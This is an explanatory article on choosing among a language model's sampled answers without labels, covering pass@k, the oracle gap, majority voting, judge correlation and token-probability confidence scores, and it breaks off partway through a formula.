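# Choosing Among Language Model Answers Without Labels: Self-Verification and the Gap to Oracle Selection

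## What are label-free selection and oracle selection?

A language model asked the same question several times will often give different answers, some right and some wrong. Label-free selection means choosing one of those answers without knowing which are right. Oracle selection uses that knowledge, so it returns a right answer whenever the model gave at least one. It requires questions with known answers, so researchers use it only to measure how much better a practical method could have done with the same set of answers.

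### Why one question gets many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the draw is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives one token 80% and another 20% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 67 to 33 at a temperature of 2 and 94 to 6 at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the more likely token.

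Each token depends on the ones before it, so sampling one different token can change the rest of an answer. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), when a model writes computer code, two runs of the same prompt may differ only in a variable name or may use entirely different algorithms.

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't end this in practice, though it should. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips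 add numbers. The resulting tiny numerical differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 completions matched.

Several providers also prevent or discourage users from changing the temperature, so users generally get sampled answers even if they don't want them. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no value. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving it at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning.

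A deployed system still has to return one answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. An autocomplete tool has no tests for the function its user is about to write, and it should show only one completion to avoid overwhelming the user. Each attempt costs more with coding agents, which read files and run commands in a loop until they judge the task finished. Jiang and colleagues point out that an engineer runs such an agent once and needs it to work. A system can generate twenty answers and show the user only one, but it needs a rule for choosing which one to show.

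### How to score a choice

Each sampled answer is a candidate, and the N candidates for one question form a pool. A label is the known truth about whether a candidate is correct, and how researchers establish it depends on the task. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) counts a program as correct only if it passes every test in the benchmark, and an answer to a reasoning problem as correct if it matches the reference answer. A candidate that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is therefore labeled correct. A label-free rule selects a candidate without using any label for the question at hand.

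Five measures follow from this:

- Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single candidate. Picking at random from the pool gives the same result on average.
- Pass@N is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate among N. It equals the accuracy of oracle selection, and some papers call it coverage.
- Selection accuracy is the share of questions on which the candidate that a rule picks is correct.
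- The oracle gap is pass@N minus selection accuracy.
- The share of headroom recovered is (selection accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1). The denominator, the headroom, is all that perfect selection could add to a random pick.

For example, a model answers four questions five times each, and a plurality vote selects the most frequent final answer for each question.

| Question | The five candidates | Accuracy of one candidate | Oracle | Plurality vote |
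|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five correct | 100% | Right | Right |
| B | Three correct, two wrong | 60% | Right | Right |
| C | One correct, three with the same wrong answer, one with another wrong answer | 20% | Right | Wrong |
| D | None correct | 0% | Wrong | Wrong |
| All four | | 45% | 75% | 50% |

The vote beats a random pick by 5 percentage points out of a possible 30, so it recovers one sixth of the headroom and leaves an oracle gap of 25 points. On A and D, every answer in the pool gives the same score, so rules can differ only on B and C. The vote fails on C because three samples made the same mistake. This is an example of correlated errors, which are mistakes that samples share more often than chance would produce. The share of headroom recovered can also be negative. A rule that got both B and C wrong would score 25%, well below a random pick, and its share would be minus two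 thirds.

Pass@N depends on the number of candidates, which makes it easy to misread. Chen and colleagues gave the standard way to estimate it. They draw n samples for a question, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one correct answer: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For question C, with one correct answer in five, the estimate for two samples is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)² gives 36%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Averaged over the four questions, the oracle figure is 45% with one sample, 57.5% with two, 65% with three, 70% with four and 75% with five. The figure rises because the oracle has more candidates to choose from, not because the model has improved.

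The formula also requires n to be the number of separate attempts at the task. Jiang and colleagues describe benchmark code that instead uses the number of unit tests in a single submission. If two submissions each pass 40% of their tests, the one with ten tests then scores 0.976 at k = 5 and the one with five scores 1.000, only because the number of tests differs.

The variety of answers in a pool matters as much as its size. With one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, since variety helps the oracle but mostly doesn't help a single draw. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) sampled five answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In 87.54% of the pools, all five answers were the same letter, so no selection rule could change the result.

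Papers use different names for these quantities. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the oracle gap the "generation-verification gap" and selection accuracy the "success rate". Hu uses "oracle gap" for the whole headroom, the distance from the first candidate to the oracle, rather than the part that a rule failed to recover. *RTSM* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, measures headroom from a run with the randomness switched off. The choice of denominator can also make a method look better. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) gives its results as a fraction of the oracle's score and reaches 97.3% on final accuracy (0.255 against 0.262). By that measure, the vote in the example reaches two thirds of the oracle's score, but a random pick already reaches 60%.

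### What the oracle bounds

No rule that picks from the pool can beat the oracle on that pool. Tomihari and Ichikawa give a two-step proof. On any single question, the picked candidate can be correct only if the pool contains a correct candidate. Averaging over questions then shows that selection accuracy is at most pass@N. The proof does not assume that the samples are independent, and it holds for every selector, whether a vote, a trained model or a human expert. Better selection can raise accuracy only as far as pass@N, and going higher requires new candidates.

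For the same reason, the bound does not cover methods that write a new answer after reading the pool. Tomihari and Ichikawa had a model criticise its candidates and then draft repairs. No selector could have solved the programming problems where all five original candidates were wrong, but this method solved 18 of 117 with Gemma 4 31B and 7 of 215 with Qwen3-32B. Errors on other problems offset these gains, and neither model's total exceeded the oracle's.

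### The kinds of label-free rule

Most label-free rules belong to one of four families.

- Votes compare the candidates' final answers and return the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the version in which one model supplies all the samples, and gave it the name self-consistency. It needs final answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or option letters.
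- Confidence scores use the probabilities that the model assigned while writing. Chen and colleagues picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token and raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.5%, where an oracle with 100 samples reached 77.5%. That is about one sixth of the headroom.
- Self-verification has the model judge candidates that it produced itself, by scoring each one or by comparing them.
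- Judging by other models hands that job to a different language model, or to a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined the scores of many such judges.

A verifier is anything that scores or accepts a candidate, including tools that are not language models, such as test suites and proof checkers.

### No labels now, or no labels ever

A selection method can use no labels when it chooses an answer and still depend on labels from training. A trained verifier takes only the question and a candidate answer as input, so it counts as label-free at test time, but someone had to mark other solutions right or wrong to train it. Self-consistency chooses by vote, which needs no labels at either stage. Wang and colleagues call it "entirely unsupervised" and contrast it with earlier methods that trained a separate verifier or re-ranker.

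Some methods fall between label-free and oracle selection. Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose a method that estimates each judge's accuracy mostly from the pattern of agreement among the judges, but it uses labels for 1% of the test set, typically five to ten question-and-answer pairs, to estimate how often candidates are correct. Programming problems often come with a few visible tests, and a rule that runs those tests uses part of the information that determines the label. Hu therefore treats selection by visible tests as a partial oracle and reports it separately from selection by tests that the model wrote.

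Labels can also affect the candidate answers a model writes. Wang and colleagues put eight hand-written worked examples before each arithmetic question, and developers now routinely train models on problems with checkable answers. Voting is still a label-free selection rule in these cases, but the earlier use of labels may well be part of the reason the most common answer is so often right.

A trained verifier is a reasonable tool for a new question when labels exist for similar ones. If nobody can label questions of that kind, a developer has to choose between a rule that needs no labels and a verifier trained on another subject, hoping that it also works on this one.

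### Why the question matters

Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that developers need to know whether a model's output is correct when they assemble training data, when they train a model to behave as intended, and when the model answers users. Human judgment is expensive, noisy and hard to scale. The proof checker Lean can check answers with certainty, but only for mathematics written in its formal language. If a label-free rule could match the oracle, much of this work could go ahead without human judges or Lean.

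An evaluator who tests a model on questions with no answer key needs another way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor faces a similar and probably harder problem when given five versions of a piece of work that is too long or too specialised to check, and must also choose without labels. Matching the oracle would not fully solve either problem. In the example, every candidate for question D is wrong, so the oracle returns a wrong answer, and a rule that matched it would do the same without warning. Oracle selection only requires ranking a correct candidate first when there is one, but an evaluator or supervisor also needs to know when there is none.

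Selection mistakes matter more when a model is trained on its own judgments, because they then affect what the model learns. Suppose a developer rewards each candidate that agrees with the plurality vote. On question C, the reward would go to the three candidates that share a wrong answer, and training would push the model away from the one correct solution it had found.

Neither the headroom nor the damage a selector does to answers that were already right can be computed without labels, so Hu recommends a small labelled audit before anyone invests in a selection method. Every published oracle gap therefore comes from questions with known answers, and applying those figures to questions that nobody can grade is an extrapolation.

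## How large is the gap, and how far can the oracle figure be trusted?

The measured gap ranges from less than one percentage point to more than fifty, depending on the model, the questions and the number of samples. A large gap can overstate what better selection could achieve, because the oracle figure counts lucky guesses and other correct answers that a careful judge would have no reason to choose.

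### From 100 samples to 10,000

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how the gap changes as a model makes thousands of attempts at each problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered 128 hard word problems from the MATH dataset 10,000 times each. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised pass@N from 82.9% to 98.44%. The paper also tested three label-free rules: a plurality vote, the answer with the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these rules was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because a rare correct answer seldom changes which answer is most common, and the reward model could not pick it out either. The oracle gap therefore grew from about 42 points to 57.

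Pass@N rose smoothly, and Brown and colleagues could fit most of their curves with c ≈ exp(ak^b), where c is pass@k, k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative constants that differ by model and task. Even tiny models improved greatly with more samples. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. The 56% is an oracle figure because the tests that identify the working fix are also the benchmark's labels. Brown and colleagues treat the gain as usable because those tests can be run, but a developer with a new bug may have no such tests.

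### Current figures

Better models still have room to improve. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives leaderboard figures for Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on tasks in a command-line interface. GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points between pass@1 and pass@5, and Fable 5.1 gains 20.9. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest single-attempt score on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at 67.2%, which means it still fails about a third of the tasks.

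The Terminal-Bench gains are the most that better selection could add. Buvanesh and colleagues also measured the oracle gap that remains after selection, using two smaller open-weight models on mathematics, code and puzzles. Each model judged 128 of its own candidates per problem. Even with SCORPIO, a method in which the model scores small random groups of candidates together, selection accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

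In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) sampled six reasoning models 32 times on each problem in four mathematics benchmarks. These include the school competitions AIME and AMC, and MATH500, a subset of MATH.

| | Pass@1 | Vote over 32 | Pass@32 | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% | 64% |
| AMC 2023 and MATH500 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 51% |
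| Average over 24 model–benchmark pairs | 76.8% | 85.9% | 91.3% | 63% |

The average headroom in the last row is 14.4 points before rounding, and the vote leaves an oracle gap of 5.4. That average gives a 30-problem AIME exam the same weight as the 500 problems of MATH500. Counting every problem equally would cut the headroom to about 7 points. Individual results vary widely. Qwen3-30B gains 0.3 points on AMC 2023, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gains 50.8 on AIME 2024, going from 29.2% to 80.0%. Each of the 30 problems on that exam is worth 3.3 points.

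Some of the gap is easy to close. Park and colleagues also ran Phi-4-reasoning, and on AIME 2024 an average of 19 of its 32 attempts ended without a final answer that a program could extract. A rule that skips those attempts will beat a random pick without checking the mathematics.

### When a selector does net harm

A small headroom leaves a selector little to gain and plenty to lose. Hu's results on GPQA Diamond, where most pools held five identical answers, show how this happens. Hu takes the first candidate as the default and lets a selector replace it. A question is recoverable if the first candidate is wrong but another is right. The selector's net gain is then:

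gain = P(recoverable) × q − P(first candidate correct) × h

Here q is the share of recoverable questions that the selector fixes, and h is the share of correct first candidates it swaps for a wrong one. Both shares include only questions where the selector gives a usable verdict.

Hu ran the 198 GPQA questions three times, giving 594 pools. The first candidate was correct in 283 pools. In only 18 others was the first candidate wrong and another correct, so a perfect selector would have added 3.03 points. A language model from the same family as the one that wrote the answers chose a correct answer in 5 of those 18 pools, but replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 15 of the 283. The formula gives 3.03% × 27.8% − 47.6% × 5.3%, a loss of about 1.7 points. The same selectors did better on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

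| Benchmark | Selector | First candidate correct | Recoverable | Fixed | Harmed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Same family | 283 of 594 | 18 | 5 | 15 | −1.68 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Different family | 283 of 594 | 18 | 6 | 20 | −2.36 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Same family | 2,089 of 2,888 | 339 | 199 | 98 | +3.50 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Different family | 2,089 of 2,888 | 339 | 175 | 118 | +1.97 points |

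The same-family selector replaced about 5% of correct answers with wrong ones on both benchmarks. It still made a net gain on LiveCodeBench because more answers were recoverable there and it recovered a larger share of them. On GPQA, the selector from a different family replaced 20 correct answers with wrong ones, so it would have made a net loss even if it had fixed all 18 recoverable answers.

Headroom requires a model that is often wrong and also varies its answers, so a weaker model does not necessarily leave more of it. When Hu sampled the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA, 94.44% of pools held identical answers and only 0.67% were recoverable, though Hu notes that more diverse sampling could change this result. In Park and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the smallest model had the most to gain.

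### Lucky guesses

When a question has few possible answers, guessing raises pass@N quickly. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. With 32 guesses, it is 99.99%. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models with self-generated problems, leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k comparison. The model in Hu's GPQA test avoided most of this inflation only because it often repeated the same answer.

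Guessing also works on questions that look open-ended. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used. They listed the most common answers in the benchmark's training set and gave the same list for every problem, without reading the problem. A list of 1,000 answers included the correct one for 73% of the problems. 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct included a correct answer for 97%, and ten of its samples combined with the list did so for 91%.

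Yona and colleagues propose subtracting the guesser's score:

normalised pass@k = (model's pass@k − list's pass@k) / (1 − list's pass@k)

This gives 0.89 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Every Pythia model scores below zero, so their large gains from repeated sampling are not evidence of hidden mathematical ability. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat harsh, because a list of 1,000 answers has no repeats, while 1,000 samples from a model usually contain many.

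### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer. Yona and colleagues read ten responses from Pythia-12B that ended in the correct answer and found faulty reasoning in nine. Stronger models do better. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade-school problems from GSM8K and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90%. Even on problems the model solved at most a tenth of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 responses, and three of the other four were to a problem whose answer key was wrong.

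These cases distort the measured gap as well as the oracle's score. Suppose the only correct answer in a pool came from faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right result. A verifier that reads the reasoning and correctly rejects the answer is still scored as having made a selection failure. That failure widens the oracle gap, even though a better verifier should reject the answer too.

One proposed correction is CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses the ordinary pass@k formula but counts a sample as correct only if its reasoning is correct too. In practice, a language model has to judge the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by inserting errors into solutions, and found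 that corrupting the reasoning barely changed how often they accepted a solution. Two of the judges accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but accepted more again when the same wrong answer ran consistently through the reasoning, so they were mostly checking that the reasoning and the answer agreed. The judge from the original metric accepted most wrong answers too.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) instead tracks how likely a model is to finish correctly from each point in its reasoning. A jump near the end suggests that the earlier steps contributed little. The paper flags such samples on AIME 2025 and concludes that pass@k can be "very inflated". A late jump may also come from a real insight, so this method gives weaker evidence than reading the solution does.

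Label errors can raise or lower the oracle's score. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve only one GSM8K problem, and that problem had a wrong answer key. Brown and colleagues also found that 35 of 122 CodeContests programming problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct, which lowers the oracle's score. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code, so some incomplete fixes could pass by chance. Repeated sampling makes such false passes more likely. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent wrong answers will pass.

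### Choosing and scoring on the same samples

An oracle that chooses between models can show a gap where none exists. Suppose five identical copies of a model each have a 5% chance of solving a problem, and a researcher samples 16 answers from each. Each copy has a 19% chance of getting at least two right, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of the five will. Picking the best copy after seeing the results makes it look like a specialist in that problem, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

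Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested for it with five versions of a vision-language model trained identically except for the random seed. They sampled 16 answers from each version on each of 240 geometry problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least 10% of a version's answers (two or more) were right. An oracle that chose the best version for each problem beat the best single version by 11.3 points.

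They then took all 80 results for each problem and split them at random into five groups of 16, which removes any real difference between the versions. The gap still averaged 9.6 points, and 7.4% of the random splits produced a gap at least as large as the original. A second test that also preserved each version's total number of correct answers gave a similar figure, 6.3%. When they chose the version using eight answers per problem and scored it on the other eight, the gap fell to 2.0 points.

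Most of the apparent gap was therefore noise, though some real difference may remain. In simulations, the tests detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time with 16 answers per version, and 90% of the time with 64. The tests did detect specialisation when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained versions on different datasets with a stronger recipe.

Ordinary pass@N does not have this problem, because it only measures whether the pool contains a correct candidate, not which model is better. But a researcher who tries twenty selection rules and reports the best one's score on the same questions used to choose it makes the same mistake, and will report too small an oracle gap.

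### Why a judge's overall correlation misleads

A judge can select answers no better than chance even if its scores correlate well with labels across a whole dataset, which is how developers often validate judges. Suppose nine of ten candidates are correct on an easy question and one of ten on a hard question, and a judge gives every candidate 90 on the easy question and 30 on the hard one. Its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with correctness, but its choices are random because all candidates for the same question are tied.

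The same thing happens less starkly in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The responses came from several Llama configurations. The labels were quality scores between 0 and 1, so the oracle picks the response with the highest label instead of a correct one. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, and the judge recovered 21.0% of the headroom. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the labels, and predicting those differences doesn't help to choose among responses to one prompt. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so 67% of the pairs it had to separate were tied.

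Right-or-wrong labels gave a similar result. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, the overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within a problem was 0.30, and selection recovered 30% of the headroom.

The results also depend on the choice of candidates. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the Chatbot Arena pools, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of headroom recovered rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge had become no better at separating the similar responses. Rescaling the judge's scores without changing their order doesn't help, because the ranking within each prompt stays the same.

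Overall correlation is still informative. Landesberg compared five judges on 500 prompts, and ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by headroom recovered. Ranking them by correlation within a prompt reversed two of them. Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower correlation than GPT-4.1-mini (0.42 vs. 0.47) but recovered more of the headroom (47.7% vs. 43.6%). When labels are available, measuring the share recovered directly is safer.

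### What a fair report of a gap must state

- The model, the sampling settings and N, preferably with results at several values of N.
- Pass@1, selection accuracy and pass@N themselves, along with how the averages weight each benchmark. A bare difference or ratio can hide a low starting point or a nearly solved test.
- The score that guessing would reach with the same number of attempts.
- How the labels were established, and what a hand check of some correct answers found, including their reasoning.
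- How many answers the rule fixed and how many it harmed. For a scoring judge, Landesberg also asks for the correlation within a prompt and the share of ties.
- A margin of error that treats the question as the unit, because 32 answers to one question are not 32 independent tests of a selector. The researcher should also have tuned the rule on different questions from those used to score it.

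## How far do votes and confidence scores go?

A plurality vote usually beats a random pick, but it stops improving after a few dozen samples because it can only select the model's most common answer. Weighting the votes by confidence scores computed from token probabilities can raise accuracy further, but using those scores alone to pick one answer works much less well.

### What a vote converges to

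Before counting votes, a program extracts each candidate's final answer and converts it to a standard form so that "1/2" and "0.5" match. It skips candidates with no readable answer and needs a rule for ties, such as alphabetical order.

By the law of large numbers, as the number of samples grows, the share that end in a given answer approaches the probability that any one sample ends in it. The vote therefore settles on the most probable answer, called the mode. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote's accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the mode is correct. The proof assumes fixed sampling settings and a single most likely answer to each question.

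Two questions can have the same pass@1 and the same coverage and still give opposite results:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct answer | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers | One at 40%, thirty at 1% each | Seven at 10% each |
| Coverage with 10 samples | 97% | 97% |
| Vote correct with 100 samples | About 11% of the time | Over 99% of the time |
| Vote correct in the limit | Never | Always |

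Coverage is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ in both cases because it depends only on how often the correct answer appears. On the first question, drawing more samples makes oracle selection more accurate but the vote less accurate. With 1,000 samples, the vote would be right less than once in 10,000 tries. On the second, 30% of the samples is enough for the correct answer to win the vote because the errors are split among seven wrong answers.

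Bay and Yearick measured the effect in two published sets of samples, one of them from Brown and colleagues.

| Questions and model | Samples | One sample | Vote | Coverage | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | About 30% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | About 43% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% | About 57% |

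These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Park and colleagues sampled newer reasoning models 32 times, and these recovered more of the headroom, 63% on average.

On MATH500, the vote stopped improving at about 64 samples, by which point it was clear which answers were common. Bay and Yearick measure the spread of answers with an effective number, 1/Σp(a)², which equals k when k answers are equally likely. It is 6.25 for the second question above, and its median on MATH500 was about 13. Only 20% of the MATH500 problems had a correct answer in more than half of their samples. Therefore, in more than half of the 45% of problems the vote got right, the correct answer was the most common but did not have a majority.

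The MATH500 data contains five sessions, and each problem's success rate barely varied between them beyond sampling noise, so the plateau did not come from an unlucky batch of samples. Running the same model again with the same settings would therefore give much the same vote. A higher temperature or more varied prompts might keep the samples from repeating the same error. Bay and Yearick specified a test of that idea in advance but left it to later work. A vote can also combine answers from different models, whose mistakes may overlap less.

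### When voting lowers accuracy

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted how often voting hurts. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

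Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and another answer is more common, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If it answers correctly 40% of the time and the correct answer is the most common, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. Qwen's largest loss on any question was 47 points, and its largest gain was 66.

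The headline rates are less surprising given that Llama scored only 34%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting over many samples will hurt on nearly any question where the most common answer is wrong but the model is sometimes right, and a model with that score has many such questions. The result doesn't show that voting hurts on most questions for a model that usually answers GPQA correctly. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but could not evaluate them comparably on paid hosting services within a small budget.

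Stronger models repeat some of their errors. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions, each worded in several equivalent ways. The models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

A system that could identify when to vote would avoid some of the harm from voting. An oracle that chose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, would raise Qwen's score to 48.6%. Part of that gain is the winner's curse, since the same samples were used to choose the number and to compute the score. Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points, rather than 14.

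Bahuguna tested two label-free ways to decide. One drew eight samples, stopped if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. With Qwen, it used about 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64, but was no more accurate (36.8% against 36.9%). Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right on only 52.5% of questions. For Llama, it was right on 28.6%, slightly less than when agreement was below 50%. That reversal may be noise, since Llama's high-agreement group had only 35 questions. Bahuguna has no explanation for why agreement predicts correctness poorly.

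The other rule was to vote only when the average entropy over a solution's tokens was high. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On the 151 questions with the necessary data, Qwen scored 31.84% with this rule, 31.79% with a vote every time and 31.82% with a single sample. Solutions averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, so the average entropy mostly reflected the wording of the explanation.

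Bahuguna then measured the margin between the log-probability of the answer letter and that of the nearest rival letter. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means odds of hundreds of millions to one. This is likely because the reasoning has fixed the answer before the model writes the letter.

The margin carried some information about which questions the model would get right, but none that Bahuguna could detect about which answer to choose:

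- Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples had a margin above 10 nats, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones.
- Between correct and wrong samples of the same question, the average difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +2.2.

These figures come from one model, and Bahuguna did not build a selector from the margin. A rule that acted only on extreme margins might still work. The full solution may also be more informative than the answer letter at its end. Bahuguna cites an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut solutions short and had reasoning models complete them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the models returned to the original answer more often when the original solution was correct than when it was wrong.

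### Voting on free text

Two programs that do the same thing rarely match character for character, so an ordinary vote usually counts them as different answers. Universal self-consistency instead puts all the candidates into one prompt and has the model choose the one most consistent with the rest.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B, including on questions with short answers, where they could compare it with an ordinary vote. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 87.3% with 8 candidates to 85.7% with 64, while the vote's rose from 89.4% to 91.0%. In some tests, the candidate pools were so long that more than a fifth of the data did not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. On programming problems, the method did worse than a single answer at temperature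 0 with Llama but better with the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, so its performance seems to depend on how well the model can compare long texts.

Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, avoid the extra model call by comparing the candidates' words:

1. For each pair of candidates, ModeX divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in either. It does the same for two-word and three-word sequences and adds the three results.
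2. It treats these sums as the strengths of links between candidates, and splits the candidates into two groups with weak links between them. The method for finding the split is called spectral clustering.
3. It keeps the larger group and repeats the split until no clean division remains.
4. It returns the candidate with the highest total similarity to the others in the final group.

A faster version, ModeX-Lite, makes one split every 100 tokens while the model is still writing and keeps only the most representative candidates.

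Choi and Li tested ModeX and ModeX-Lite on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with 16 candidates per problem from a Qwen model. Single candidates solved 69.9% of the problems on average, ModeX solved 75.6%, and ModeX-Lite solved 78.7%. A language model that read all 16 candidates and chose one solved only 65.2%. Picking the candidate with the highest average log-probability solved 73.2%, four problems fewer than ModeX. With candidates from CodeLlama-7B, log-probability did better than ModeX, solving 33.5% compared with 32.3%.

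On news summaries with Qwen, ModeX and log-probability have identical results on all four quality measures. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison needs checking.

ModeX probably has the same weakness as an ordinary vote. If most of the programs contain the same bug, they will tend to form the largest group.

### How confidence scores work

The software that samples each token already has the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so these scores require almost no extra computation. Asking the model in words whether its answer is true is a separate method.

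Average log-probability, which Chen and colleagues used for Codex, considers only the tokens that the software drew:

average log-probability = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i, given the question and the preceding tokens. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability, so the candidate with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest average log-probability.

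The measure can favor repetitive answers, because a model that gets stuck repeating itself assigns high probability to each repetition. Kang and colleagues found that answers with no readable conclusion often scored well, and that the score tended to rise with length. On LiveBench-Math, a set of newer mathematics problems, accuracy when picking by this score was 20.4% with 8 candidates and 18.3% with 32.

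Kang and colleagues propose self-certainty, which uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j))

V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at step i. The score is zero when every token is equally likely and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of about 2.1. Every token has equal weight in the sum, so the score depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the score was largely unrelated to answer length.

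An average over a whole solution can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, address this with DeepConf. It first computes a confidence for each token from the k most likely options at that step:

token confidence = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pᵢ(j)

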